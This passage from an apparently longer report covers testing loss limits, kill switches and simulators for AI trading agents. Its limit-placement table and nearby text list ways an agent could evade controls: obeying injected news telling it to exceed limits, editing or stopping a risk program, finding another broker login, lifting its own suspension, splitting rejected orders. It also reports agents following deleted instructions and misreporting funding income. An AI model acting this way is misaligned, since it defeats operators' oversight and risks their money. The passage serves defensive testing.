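Professional brokers also get external limits wrong. FINRA's *Market Access* lists firms with inappropriate capital thresholds, daily limits or credit limits. Some relied on vendors' tools without understanding how they worked. Others let a trading venue set their thresholds for bond orders, and some of these firms weren't sure what the thresholds were.

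Limits at the broker can be hard for customers to test. Customers who can't change a limit can't lower it for a drill, and they may not know where it is set. The paper account may not apply it at all. An operator can add a lower limit in a separate program, such as a $500 order cap in front of a broker's $5,000 cap. The lower cap is easy to drill, and the broker's cap remains as a backup. The operator can also check one broker limit cheaply on a small live account. The broker should reject an order for $1,050 of shares in a $1,000 cash account, and if it doesn't, the operator owes only $50.

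### Bad trades inside the limits

An external limit can check an order's size, but usually not whether the order is sensible. The median DXAP position lost 33 basis points, or about $17 on $5,000. If every trade lost that much, an agent with $10,000 could make 60 trades before reaching a 10% drawdown, and a $5,000 order cap would allow all of them. It would also allow an order for the wrong company, or a sale the agent made because of a fake headline.

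A fixed limit may also allow far more risk on some days than on others. At a leverage of 5, a 20% move against the position wipes out the money behind it. In the calmest sixth of DXAP's positions, the typical price movement (the standard deviation) was about 0.3% an hour, or roughly 1.5% a day (multiplying by √24), so a 20% move would be about 13 times that daily figure. In the most volatile sixth, the typical movement was about 8.6% a day, and a 20% move would be just over twice that. An agent would have to cut its leverage from 5 to about 0.9 in these volatile markets to carry the same risk as in the calmest ones.

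Barton and colleagues therefore recommend that the order-placing software, not the prompt, should scale leverage to recent volatility. The limit is still external, but it now depends on a volatility calculation that needs its own drills. For example, if the price feed freezes, measured volatility falls towards zero and the permitted leverage rises.

Barton and colleagues tested a more selective check, in which a small language model read each order after the agent had written it and flagged the riskiest tenth. This caught 71 of the 205 liquidations, compared with 57 for a method that used only ordinary trading data. About eight in nine of the flagged orders would not have ended in liquidation, so blocking them all would have stopped many ordinary trades. They call the result provisional. Such a check also makes the limit depend on a language model, so the operator would again have to test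 a model's behavior.

### What is left to test on paper

Once the limits are outside the trading system, a long record of good behavior in paper trading matters less. The operator should instead use the paper account to test whether the system can change or bypass the limits.

A risk program that runs separately but on the same computer may still be within the trading system's reach. Two of the seven code releases that Wang and Saxena examined, ContestTrade and FinRobot, run model-written code directly on the operator's machine. That code might be able to edit a risk program's settings or shut it down. FinRobot can also reveal an access key to the model when a download fails. That key only fetches data, but an agent that obtained a broker login in the same way could send orders that bypass the risk check.

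| Where the limit is | How the trading system could get past it | Test on the paper account |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | The model ignores it, or hidden text contradicts it | Put an instruction to exceed the limit in a news item |
| In the trading program | A fault or an update disables it | Repeat the drill after every change |
| In a separate program on the same computer | The agent edits the settings or stops the program | Try both with the agent's permissions |
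| In a separate service that holds the broker login | The agent finds another login | Search its files and memory for logins, then try to reach the broker directly |
| At the broker | The agent's login can change the account settings | Try to raise the limit with that login |

The operator also needs to see what the agent does after a rejection. Suppose the order cap is $500 and the operator tells the agent to buy $2,000 of a stock. The agent might give up, resend the same order all day, or send four $500 orders. Only a cap on the total over a period, like the one in the market access rule, would stop the four smaller orders. If the cap covers only shares, the agent might also switch to options. None of this requires bad intent, since the model may treat the rejection as an obstacle to carrying out its instructions.

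An agent may keep following an instruction after it has been deleted. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that was no longer in its settings, and it still cited the deleted text three weeks later. An operator who no longer wants an agent to trade a certain stock should therefore also block the stock in the external program, then test the block by asking the agent to buy the stock in paper trading.

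The operator can still change the limits, and may be tempted to raise them during a loss. One remedy is to apply reductions immediately but delay increases until the next trading day. This delay is also a limit, so the operator should test it by trying to get around it during a simulated loss.

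## Whether simulated losses match live losses

A drawdown trigger can work in every paper-trading test and still allow a live account to lose twice as much as its operator expected. The loss depends on the prices at which the exit orders fill, which a paper account can only estimate.

### How a paper account fills an order

An exchange or a trading firm fills live orders, while the broker's software fills paper orders using real quotes. Alpaca matches every paper order with the best price currently quoted on American exchanges, so an order to sell at the going price (a market order) fills at the highest price any buyer is bidding. A limit order specifies a price, so an order to buy at $49 doesn't fill until a seller asks $49 or less.

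Alpaca's simulator does not account for the number of shares on offer, an order's own effect on the price, price changes while the order is in transit, its place in the queue behind earlier orders, or regulatory fees. It also charges no fee for borrowing shares to sell short.

Interactive Brokers' *Paper Trading Account* (2021), which the broker updated in October 2026, describes a simulator that also has access to only the best quoted price. If a market order sent to a particular exchange fills only in part, the simulator rejects the rest, which a real exchange might not do. An operator who practices closing a position there could find most of it still open. The trading system isn't necessarily at fault, but it should detect this and try again. When nobody is quoting a price on the other side, the simulator holds a market order until somebody does.

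Interactive Brokers' account page suggests using paper trading accounts to test strategies, but the company tells programmers to use them "exclusively for understanding how tools function". That narrower use is enough for most drills, since they test whether a tool functions, but not for estimating a loss.

Some omissions make a paper account look worse than a live one. In a lesson for customers, Interactive Brokers says that its paper accounts model margin realistically but don't process dividends or stock splits. In a two-for-one split, the share price halves and a live customer's share count doubles. A paper customer whose share count stayed the same would appear to have lost half the holding's value, which would set off almost any drawdown trigger.

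Alpaca's staff have defended the simulator on the company's forum. A reply in *Paper Trading market orders fill delay* says that most live orders also fill within 9 milliseconds, that few fill in parts, and that delays don't change the average price. It concludes that paper results will generally resemble live ones for a strategy that sends a reasonable number of orders. A reply in *Paper trading order fulfillment delay* says that orders of a reasonable size in widely traded stocks don't move the price, partly because trading firms usually fill them away from the exchanges.

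Both points are probably right about ordinary orders, but emergency exits can have much higher slippage. If one order in 100 is an emergency exit with 0.3% slippage and the other 99 have none, the average slippage is 0.003%. A simulator can therefore be accurate on average and still miss most of the cost of an emergency exit.

### The DX paper engine

Barton and colleagues disclose that DX Research Group's paper engine for the DXAP agents filled orders at the mark price, the reference price for valuing positions, with no slippage. It charged trading fees but no funding, a regular payment between traders betting on a rise and those betting on a fall. It also liquidated positions roughly twice as late as Hyperliquid, the real venue, would have.

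The late liquidations came from a placeholder in the margin rule. A venue liquidates a position when the trader's own money falls below a set share of the position's value, m. At a leverage of 5, that money starts at 20% of the position. After a price fall of f, it has shrunk to 20% − f, and the position is worth 1 − f of its original value. Liquidation therefore comes when

f = (20% − m) ÷ (1 − m)

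The paper engine set m at 0.4%, so the price had to fall 19.7%. Half of that is about 10%.

Suppose a $10,000 account holds a $10,000 position backed by $2,000 of margin and has a 15% drawdown trigger. In paper trading, the trigger closes the position when the price has fallen 15%, at a loss of $1,500. A live venue that liquidates after a 10% fall closes the position at a loss of about $1,000, before the trigger fires, and the system can then open another position. If the price falls 12% and recovers, the paper account shows no loss, while the live account has lost about $1,000. Barton and colleagues accept that real liquidations would come "earlier and larger".

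The effect of missing funding payments builds more slowly. If a trader holds a $50,000 position and pays a hypothetical 0.01% every eight hours, the cost is $15 a day, or $450 over 30 days. In a $10,000 account, that is a 4.5% loss, close to a 5% drawdown trigger, even if the price doesn't change. Some DXAP agents claimed to have earned funding income that the engine never paid, which is another reason a trigger shouldn't rely on the agent's report of its account.

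From 8 June to 26 July, the fleet lost $217,000 with fees at a standard rate and $148,000 without them. A simulator that also left out fees would have missed almost a third of the loss.

DX Research Group also had 5,035 real-money fills, on trades of $14 to $2,000, which could have shown how closely its engine matched live trading. But Barton and colleagues pooled paper and live accounts in their analysis, so their results don't measure the difference.

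### Four parts of a loss

The loss at a stop has four parts: the trigger level, the price move before the system detects the loss and gets out, slippage on the exit orders, and any gap in prices.

Suppose a $10,000 account uses $40,000 of borrowed money to buy 1,000 shares at $50. Its 5% drawdown trigger fires at a loss of $500, when the share price falls to $49.50. By the time the exit order arrives, the price has dropped to $49.10, which costs another $400 (0.8% of the original $50,000 position).

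At that moment, buyers want only 200 shares at $49.10. The next 300 sell at $49.00, and the last 500 at $48.86. The average price is $48.95, so slippage costs $150, or 0.3%. A simulator that uses only the best price would record all 1,000 shares as sold at $49.10.

| Part of the loss | Simulator with instant exit and no slippage | Simulator with the delay but no slippage | Live account |
|---|---|---|---|
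| Trigger level | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Price move before the exit | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| Slippage | $0 | $0 | $150 |
| Gap | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $500 (5%) | $900 (9%) | $1,050 (10.5%) |

The same calculation works for other accounts:

final drawdown ≈ d + L × (m + s + g)

Here d is the trigger level, and L is the position's value divided by the account's peak value. The terms m, s and g are the price move before the exit, the slippage and the gap, each as a percentage of the position. In the example, the final drawdown is 5% + 5 × (0.8% + 0.3%) = 10.5%. Without borrowing, L is 1 and the final drawdown is 6.1%.

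An operator can also use the formula to find the trigger for a given loss limit. To keep the final loss to 10%, the trigger would have to be at 4.5%. No trigger can keep it to 5% with this position, because delay and slippage alone cost 5.5%. The operator would have to hold less stock. With a $20,000 position, delay and slippage would cost 2.2% of the account, and a trigger at 2.8% would keep the final loss to 5%.

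Paper drills are good at checking the trigger level and can measure much of the delay, but the loss during that delay depends on how fast the market is moving. For a calm stock index with 15% annual volatility, a typical one-minute move is about 0.05%, or $24 on this position. A 0.8% fall in a minute, about 17 times as large, would be rare on an ordinary day, but loss limits tend to trigger on unusual days.

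An overnight price gap can add more to the loss than everything else combined. Suppose the shares close at $49.60, with the account down $400 and the trigger not yet fired, and open the next morning at $47.60. The account is now down $2,400 before the system can sell anything. The first $500 of that is the loss allowed by the trigger level, and the other $1,900 comes from the gap. The same $150 of slippage brings the total loss to $2,550, or 25.5% of the account.

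### The Swiss franc, 15 January 2015

For more than three years, the Swiss National Bank stopped the euro from falling below 1.20 francs. At 9:30 a.m. London time on 15 January 2015, it announced without warning that it would no longer do so. *Judgment Day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses the order book of EBS, the main electronic market for the franc, to reconstruct what happened next. The price hardly moved for 44 seconds, then broke through 1.20. A few times during the next minute, EBS had no buyers of euros for several seconds, so a stop order to sell euros there could not have filled at any price.

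A decision by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service describes a customer of Saxo Capital Markets, Saxo Bank's British arm, whose account fell below its required margin. This triggered an automatic order to close his euro–franc options. He hadn't placed the order himself, but it worked much like a stop order. At 9:30:52, the firm confirmed that it had closed the options at 1.1860, which left him with £41,789. At about 9 p.m., it changed the price to roughly 0.96, which left him owing £739,141.

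The first confirmation resembled a paper fill because the firm's software used the prices on its feed. Between 9:30 and 9:32, however, the firm's parent executed only 11% of the volume it tried to trade, and the firm called the quotes "ghost prices". The ombudsman disagreed because the parent had executed just over half of what it wanted in the first minute. The ombudsman found that the firm should not have changed the price.

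In Denmark, another customer challenged the new price on a stop-loss order, but the banking complaints board upheld the price. *Saxo Bank Wins Swiss Franc Case* (Kimberley, 2019) reports that the Danish Supreme Court later ruled that Saxo was not at fault for filling orders below their stop levels.

The fall from 1.1860 to 0.96 is about 19%. In the example account with $50,000 of stock, a fall that large between the trigger and the exit would cost about another $9,500 and leave nothing in the account. Because a confirmed fill may not be final, operators can also rehearse this case by sending the system a corrected fill several hours after the original and checking that it recalculates the drawdown.

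An operator who replays that morning should check how the data were cleaned. Breedon and colleagues removed five trades at 0.0015 francs per euro, which EBS had confirmed were traders' errors. Removing them makes sense for research, but a stop condition should keep working when it receives a price like that.

### American shares, 24 August 2015

In the first 15 minutes of trading on 24 August 2015, 40% of NASDAQ-100 companies and more than 20% of S&P 500 companies traded over 10% below the previous day's close. CFA Institute's *Did Investor Stop Orders or Liquidity Disincentives Cause Aug 15 Flash Crash* (2016) cites these figures from *Equity Market Volatility*, a research note by SEC staff.

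InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes a financial adviser whose 15% stops resulted in 30% losses. On a $10,000 holding, that is a loss of $3,000 instead of the expected $1,500. By midday, prices had mostly returned to where they were before the market opened.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-19* (2016) explains why a stop order can do this. Once the price reaches the stop level, the order becomes a market order and is filled at whatever price is available. Many such orders may have arrived together that morning. In Markets Media's *Industry Seeks to Short Stop Orders*, a New York Stock Exchange executive said the exchange received six times as many market orders as before in the first half hour, while market makers were withdrawing. The exchange later decided to stop accepting stop-loss orders, according to NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity*.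 A broker can still offer them, but its own software then has to monitor the price and send the order, which adds a step to test.

A stop-limit order prevents sales below a set price. It would have helped many sellers in August 2015, when prices recovered within hours. But a euro holder with a limit at 1.18 francs that January would probably have been stuck with a falling position, because the old exchange rate didn't come back. The operator has to choose between the risk of selling at a very bad price and the risk of not selling at all, and drills can't determine which to accept.

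A paper account running on 24 August would have shown the gap because it uses real quotes, but it would have missed the slippage on a large order. Few paper runs include such a day, so an operator usually has to simulate a gap in a drill.

### Calibrating a simulator with small live orders

Supporters of paper testing can reply that the simulator should be harsher. An operator can add measured delays and slippage, along with the venue's real fees and margin rules. *Order Fill*, part of the documentation for the replay simulator HftBacktest, similarly recommends testing in the live market and then adjusting the simulation to account for the differences.

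Small live orders can provide the measurements:

1. **Send the same order to both accounts.** The operator places a small live order and an identical paper order at the same moment, and records the quote when the system decided to trade, the quote when the order arrived, and the fill.
2. **Separate delay from slippage.** If the best bid is $50.00 at the decision and $49.98 on arrival, and the shares sell at $49.97, the delay cost 0.04% and slippage cost 0.02%.
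3. **Include fast markets.** Some of the orders should go out in the first minutes of trading or just after scheduled news. Fills from a quiet afternoon say little about an emergency exit.
4. **Use a bad fill, not the average one.** The worst of 59 independent fills has a 95% chance of being at least as bad as the true 95th percentile, because 0.95^59 is about 5%. Reaching the 99th percentile with the same confidence takes 299 fills.
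5. **Check the result on new orders.** The operator applies the harsher delay and slippage to the simulator, then sees whether the next batch of live fills is usually better than it predicts.

Comparing individual fills in the paper and live accounts is better than comparing the accounts' total profits. Barton and colleagues ran identical setups on schedules 15 minutes apart, and in one pair the first lost $88 while the second made $21. Timing alone could cause a difference of that size between a paper account and a live one.

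Adding delay everywhere can also be a mistake, because a simulator may already be too slow. In *Paper Trading Fill Delays of 50–260 Seconds*, an Alpaca user complained in December 2025 that paper limit orders were filling minutes after the market reached their price. Pairing the orders would also reveal this problem.

The operator still can't learn the cost of selling $50,000 of stock from small fills, because a $100 order usually fits within the quantity available at the best price. The operator can estimate that cost from a record of the full order book, as in the example above, and then measure it at each step of a staged deployment. The estimate may be too low, since other traders may withdraw their bids once the selling starts.

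Calibration doesn't help much with gaps either, because a few hundred small orders will probably not include one. The operator has to assume a gap size and limit the position to suit it. Assuming at least 10% seems reasonable, given how many large companies fell further than that in August 2015. An operator who could accept losing $2,000 of a $10,000 account to a 10% gap could hold at most $20,000 of stock overnight, wherever the trigger is set.

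## Whether revoking access stops the trading

A loss can keep growing while the operator tries to switch the system off. "Switching it off" can mean any of six actions, and most off switches perform only one or two.

| Action | Who can do it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the program or model that chooses the trades | The owner, or the company that hosts it | Orders already sent, and open positions |
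| Block new orders | The owner, the broker or the exchange | Orders already accepted, and positions that the block may make impossible to sell |
| Cancel open orders | The owner, the broker or the exchange | Positions, and the program, which can send new orders |
| Close positions | The owner or the broker | The program, which can buy again |
| Withdraw credentials | The owner or the broker | Accepted orders, positions, and any second login |
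| Prevent a restart | Whoever controls the server and its schedules | Everything already at the broker |

When Robinhood (2026) launched its agent accounts, it told customers that they could pause trading by disconnecting the agent with one tap. But a disconnected agent can no longer cancel its orders, because it places and cancels orders through the same connection. The customer has to find any remaining orders and cancel them by hand. In its employee test, Robinhood said it had no obligation to cancel them.

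### Keys, connections and broker blocks

A program usually logs in to a broker with an API key, which works like a password. Deleting the key blocks further messages sent with it, but orders the broker has already accepted normally stay open.

Some AI agents connect to a brokerage account through another company's service, which stores the customer's access tokens (digital passes to the account). FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood* describes one such service. Its disconnect button deletes the stored tokens but revokes access only "where Robinhood supports it". A customer should therefore disconnect at the broker too, in case a copy of the token still works.

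An operator can block trading at the broker without finding every key. Alpaca's *Account Configurations* includes a setting that lets the owner suspend all new orders. Alpaca's *Trading Account* lists this separately from the blocks that Alpaca can impose if it suspects wrongdoing, one of which also stops transfers. Programs can change the owner's setting through the same interface they use for trading, so a trading system could lift its own suspension if its key has permission to do so. An operator can check this on a paper account by suspending trading and then trying to resume it with the system's key.

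### Exchange kill switches and lost connections

Exchanges offer kill switches to trading firms and the brokers behind them, but usually not to retail customers. CME Group's *Kill Switch*, for its American futures markets, blocks new orders in less than a second and cancels existing ones, which can take longer. It doesn't cancel orders while a market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens. The blocked firm can't send closing orders through the same connection, so the switch makes it harder to close open positions.

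According to CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch*, a trading firm and the clearing firm that guarantees its trades can each block the trading firm's connections. The trading firm can't remove its clearing firm's block, which is the kind of external limit discussed earlier. But if two people at the trading firm have access to the kill switch, one can undo the other's block.

A separate CME Group service, *Cancel on Disconnect*, cancels orders when a connection fails. The exchange waits for one agreed interval without a message, sends a test message, and waits for another interval before it closes the connection. With a 30-second interval, orders could stay open for about a minute. The service does not cancel orders that the firm marked to last beyond the day. It also does not act when a program logs out properly, so an operator who shuts the program down normally can leave its orders in the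 market.

The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken instead uses a timer called a dead man's switch. It recommends that the program set the timer to 60 seconds and renew it every 15 to 30 seconds. If the program stops running, its orders stay open for another 30 to 60 seconds, and then Kraken cancels every order in the account, including any protective ones. The cancellation doesn't block new orders, and the timer stays off until a program sets it again. The timer also doesn't help if a program malfunctions but keeps renewing it.

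### Permissions on a blockchain

Hyperliquid is a futures exchange that runs on a blockchain. An owner can approve an "agent wallet", a separate key that signs orders for the main account. According to Chainstack's *approveAgent*, an agent wallet can place and cancel orders but can't withdraw funds.

Hyperliquid's *Nonces and API wallets* says that an API wallet's permission to trade ends when the wallet expires, the account runs out of money, or the owner registers a replacement. A new wallet replaces an old one only if both have the same name or both are unnamed. An owner who forgets that the bot's wallet has a name could register an unnamed one and leave the bot trading.

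Approving an old wallet again is also risky. Each signed order carries a number, called a nonce, that prevents anyone from submitting it twice. Hyperliquid may erase its record of used nonces after the owner removes the wallet, so if the owner restores the same wallet, someone who kept an old signed order might be able to submit it again. Hyperliquid strongly advises creating a new wallet instead. It also rejects nonces more than two days old, so the risk should be brief for programs that follow its recommendation to use the current time as the nonce.

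Agent wallets expire after 90 days by default, according to devmike's *Agent wallets and vaults*, a guide to third-party software. The expiry comes far too late to help in an emergency, but it is useful when an owner has forgotten about a bot. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends time-limited credentials and separate identities for AI agents in general. An operator should know the expiry date, because a program that loses its permission while holding a position can't close it.

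### Ways that trading continues

An order sent just before a block may reach the broker after the operator's request to cancel all orders. The operator should therefore list the open orders again a few seconds later. Staff at CME's support desk do the same, according to CME Group's *Support from the CME Global Command Center (GCC)*. An order can also fill before the cancellation arrives, leaving the operator with a new position to manage. CME Group can accept a mass cancellation request and then cancel nothing because the market's current state doesn't allow it, so an accepted request doesn't show that the orders were cancelled.

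Disconnecting a system from outside doesn't remove its orders either. If CME closes a malfunctioning firm's connection, the firm's orders stay active unless it has signed up for cancellation on disconnect. The firm can cancel them by phone, but only through a registered contact who has a CME login and can answer security questions.

Retail customers face a similar problem. Robinhood's *Cancel or replace an order* explains that if a trading halt begins after Robinhood has sent a fractional order (one that includes part of a share) to the market, the customer can't cancel it, and it executes when the halt ends. An agent told to buy $100 of a stock will often place fractional orders.

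A leftover stop order can open an unintended short position much later. Suppose the operator sells the account's 100 shares by hand but forgets to cancel a stop order to sell them at $45. If the price falls to $45 the next week, the order leaves the account short. Alpaca allows short selling in accounts with at least $2,000 unless the owner switches it off.

The system may also have a second connection. Robinhood gives instructions for connecting seven AI products, and a customer who connected two of them may have to disconnect both. At CME, a firm has to send a separate instruction for each connection it wants to block, unless it blocks access for the whole firm.

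Stopping the program may not help much if something restarts it. Many operators run a supervisor, a small program that restarts the trading system after a crash and does the same after a deliberate stop. A schedule can also restart it, and Robinhood's employee testers could also create automations that responded to market conditions. A block on orders may expire. FX News Group's *Cboe Futures Exchange to provide “Kill Switch” functionality via Secure Web API* reported in 2021 that Cboe's new order block would not last into the next trading day. If a firm relied on the block overnight and left its program running, the program could have started trading again in the morning.

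Finally, the operator may delete the only key that could have cancelled open orders and closed positions. Raxx's *Rotation SOP*, a small firm's internal instructions for replacing a live Alpaca key, warns that the old key stops working immediately and can't be restored. Raxx keeps trading paused until the new key passes its checks. A spare emergency key avoids most of this problem. Kraken's *Cancel All Orders* accepts a key that can cancel orders but not create them, and BitMEX lets keys with the order-cancel permission use its dead man's switch. Such a key is fairly safe to give to a colleague, but it probably can't sell what the account holds, because a sale requires a new order.

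### Why the order of steps matters

Suppose a faulty program sends an order to buy 10 shares at about $50 every ten seconds. The operator notices after 55 seconds, when four of the six orders sent have filled and two are still open. A supervisor restarts the program ten seconds after it stops. The table compares two ways to respond, using made-up but plausible times.

| Seconds after the first bad order | Stopping the program first | Blocking the account first |
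|---|---|---|
| 55 | The operator stops the program | The operator suspends trading at the broker, which takes effect at 57 seconds |
| 60 | – | The operator asks the broker to cancel all open orders |
| 62 | – | The broker confirms one cancellation and reports that the other order has filled |
| 65 | The supervisor restarts the program, which sends three more orders by 85 seconds | The program keeps trying, and the broker rejects its orders |
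| 90 | The operator deletes the key, with three orders still open | The operator has stopped the supervisor and the program, and deletes the program's key |
| 100 | The emergency script fails, because it used the same key | The operator lifts the block and decides what to do with the shares |
| 250 | The operator logs in to the website and cancels two orders; the third has filled | – |

The time to stop is 250 seconds in the first case and 62 seconds in the second. The first operator ends up with 70 unwanted shares and the second with 50.

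The second operator blocked new orders before cancelling the open ones. If the operator had cancelled first, the program could have placed another order at 60 seconds. The operator also deleted the key before lifting the block, because a restarted program could otherwise have resumed buying.

The operator did nothing for the first 55 of the 62 seconds. Halving that delay would save about 27 seconds, while making every later step instantaneous would save only seven. An automatic alert may therefore shorten the time to stop more than a faster kill switch would, and a drill should record when the operator noticed the fault as well as when each step finished.

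### What a paper account can rehearse

Most of this sequence works on a paper account. The operator can run the faulty program above, time each step, and reboot the server to see what restarts. Alpaca's paper system also has the suspension setting, so the operator can test whether it blocks sales and still allows cancellations.

Paper drills are also an easy way to test people. The operator can give the written steps to somebody who didn't build the system and time them without warning. The instructions should name at least two people who may stop trading without asking anyone. Knight's staff had no such procedure in 2012, and at Citigroup the staff who usually watched the orders were on leave.

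A paper drill doesn't test the live login, because Alpaca and Interactive Brokers both require a separate login for paper trading. Someone who has practiced only on paper may not know where the live key is, or may delete the paper key in a panic and think live trading has stopped. Raxx's instructions cover that mistake and tell staff to pause both accounts. A paper account also can't show how long the broker's support desk takes to answer on a busy morning. Alpaca doesn't send paper orders to an exchange, so a quick paper cancellation is weak evidence that a live one would be as quick.

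### A live drill with one share

A live drill needs only one small position and one small open order. Suppose a widely traded stock costs $50. The system buys one share and places an order to buy another at $45, good until cancelled. The operator should be willing to own both shares.

1. **List every way in.** This includes keys, connected AI products, schedules, and other computers that hold a copy of the login.
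2. **Start the clock and block new orders.** The system then tries to buy one more share at $45, and the broker should reject the order.
3. **Cancel the open order.** The operator confirms this in the broker's own record, preferably from a different device, and records the time to stop.
4. **Stop the supervisor, the schedules and the program.** The operator reboots the server and checks that nothing restarts.
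5. **Delete the system's key and try to use it from every place on the list.** An attempted order would prove nothing here, because the block would reject it anyway. The operator should ask for the account balance instead, which the block allows but a deleted key should not.
6. **Lift the block and sell the share through the owner's login.** This shows that the owner can still close positions without the system's key.
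7. **Look again on the next trading day.** There should be no new orders, even after any overnight schedule has run.

If the broker accepts the test order in step 2 and both orders then fill, the operator will have spent $140 on three shares. The drill should also include a call to the support desk to ask how to cancel an order by phone and what information the caller must have ready. The drill can't show how well the procedure would work with hundreds of open orders, so the operator still needs a simulator to test that.

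### Halting or flattening a single account

Once new orders have stopped, the operator still has to decide whether to keep the open positions. They can keep losing money during the investigation, but a forced sale may lose more, particularly if the alarm was false.

Suppose the account holds $10,000 of a stock with 30% annual volatility and no expected gain or loss. With about 252 trading days in a year, a typical one-day move is 30% ÷ √252, or about 1.9%. If returns follow a normal distribution, the account would lose at least $311 (3.1%) on one day in twenty. Holding the stock costs nothing on average, while selling it removes the risk of such a loss but incurs slippage. If slippage is 0.05%, the sale costs $5 and is probably worth it. If the stock trades thinly and slippage is 3%, the sale costs $300, nearly as much as the loss on such a bad day.

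The case for closing positions is stronger when the account has borrowed money. A $10,000 account holding $50,000 of the same stock would lose at least $1,554, more than 15% of the account, on the worst 5% of days. The case is also stronger for short positions, because their potential loss is unlimited.

Whether to close positions also depends on the reason for the stop. If the price feed froze but the positions are correct, the operator may have no reason to sell. If the system's record of its positions is wrong, letting it close them could sell shares that it doesn't own. A command that works from the broker's record is safer, such as Alpaca's *Close All Positions*, which can also cancel open orders first. Its reply lists a separate result for each position, because some may close while others fail. A partial close can be dangerous if one position protects another, so in the options trade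 described earlier, the operator should buy back the sold put before selling the protective one.

A middle course is to halt the system but leave a protective stop order at the broker. A command that cancels all orders will remove this one too, so the operator has to place it again. Even then, the order may fill well below its stop level.

If an account holds widely traded shares without borrowing, it seems reasonable to halt trading first and give a named person a deadline, perhaps 30 minutes, to decide what to do with the position. If nobody responds, a separate program with its own key sells it. If the account is leveraged or short, the same program should probably start closing positions immediately, because the broker may do so anyway if losses continue.

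## How limits behave when markets are under stress

Closing a leveraged position immediately may be the right choice for a single account, but if thousands of accounts do it in the same minute, their sales push the price down and set off more limits. A paper account can't show this, because a paper order never moves the price. If 10,000 paper accounts each sold 300 shares at the same moment, the broker's simulator could fill all 3 million shares at the best bid, and each operator would record that the limit had passed its test.

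### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices collapsed and recovered within an hour on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets. CNNMoney (2010) reports that worries about European debt had already put the market under stress that day. Then one large investor used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010).

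The algorithm limited its selling to a target of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the algorithm took no account of price or time. A cap like this slows the seller down in a quiet market, but it fails when volume rises for a reason other than new buyers.

High-frequency traders, firms that buy and sell within seconds, absorbed the first sales and then began passing the contracts among themselves. In the worst 15 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Under the 9% rule, that trading alone allowed the algorithm to sell about 2,430 more contracts. The official summary, reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010) on the blog Can Turtles Fly, describes this loop, in which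 the traders' selling raised the volume and the algorithm sold faster.

At the same time, orders to buy E-Minis shrank from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million. The price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to the official report, as quoted in Mother Jones (2010). Arbitrageurs, who trade on price differences between markets, spread the fall to other venues within minutes.

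Many firms' automated systems paused, as designed, when prices moved past preset thresholds, so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause protected the firm, but together the pauses removed buyers from a falling market. Where market makers had withdrawn, the only bids left for some sell orders were stub quotes, which are placeholder prices, such as one cent, at which nobody expects to trade.

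The E-Mini began to recover after a different kind of pause, when an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped all trading in the contract for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. The halt gave buyers time to return. So it matters whether a halt applies to one trader or to the whole market.

An operator can test part of this in paper trading. If a system's cap is based on volume, the operator can feed it a falling price with rapidly rising volume and see whether it sells faster. A fixed cap on orders per minute would prevent that. The test can't show whether anyone would have been buying.

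### Forced closures in crypto, 10 October 2025

An exchange can still sell a trading system's leveraged positions after the system has been stopped. On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices fell sharply after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of leveraged positions within a day, by the most widely quoted count. These closures work like stop-losses that the trader can't cancel, and each one adds to the selling that triggers the next.

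Several exchanges also closed profitable positions, a practice called auto-deleveraging. An exchange does this when it can't sell a losing position in the market and its reserve can't cover the loss. This removes the protection of anyone who holds the profitable position as a hedge. For example, an account that holds $10,000 of a coin and a $10,000 short position against it loses nothing overall when the price falls. If the exchange closes the short, the next 10% fall costs the account $1,000.

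A halt is the wrong response here, because it leaves the unhedged half in place. The operator can rehearse this by deleting the short position from the paper account's reported data and checking whether the system detects the change and reduces the other side. The system may have to do this while the venue is working badly. Binance, the largest exchange, acknowledged that parts of its platform malfunctioned briefly during the fall, and some customers complained that their stop orders had failed.

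### A simulated market with up to 800 agents

Neither episode shows what AI agents would do. Wang and Saxena found no loss limits outside the model in the published code they audited. They then built a simulated market to estimate what the lack of such limits might cost.

The first step was to measure how three language models trade. Each model received each of 108 market descriptions three times and had to answer each time with one order: buy, sell or hold. It held 300 shares, either just bought or at a 3% loss. The price change over the last five minutes ranged from −6% to +6%, and half of the descriptions included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company.

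DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they received the report, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. Nearly all of these orders sold the whole position. The models differed more when only the price had changed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after falls, but sometimes sold once its position was losing money.

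Wang and Saxena then put 0 to 800 agents with these habits into a market for one asset, and ran each setting 50 times. Each run lasts one simulated hour. The asset is always really worth $100, and the price moves each second by

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

λ is the price impact of one share. It starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold when the market is volatile, to imitate thinning liquidity. "Value traders" buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, with the agents' decisions staggered. Wang and Saxena measured this 240-second delay in TradingAgents.

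A little arithmetic explains most of the results. Steady selling pushes the price down until the value traders buy as fast as the sellers sell, so

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

One simulated shock is a program that sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or 733 a second. Dividing that rate by 80 gives a price drop of $9.17, and the simulated price fell 9.2% when no agents were present. A smaller program sells 120,000 shares in ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a drop of 2.5%, and the simulation gave 2.6%.

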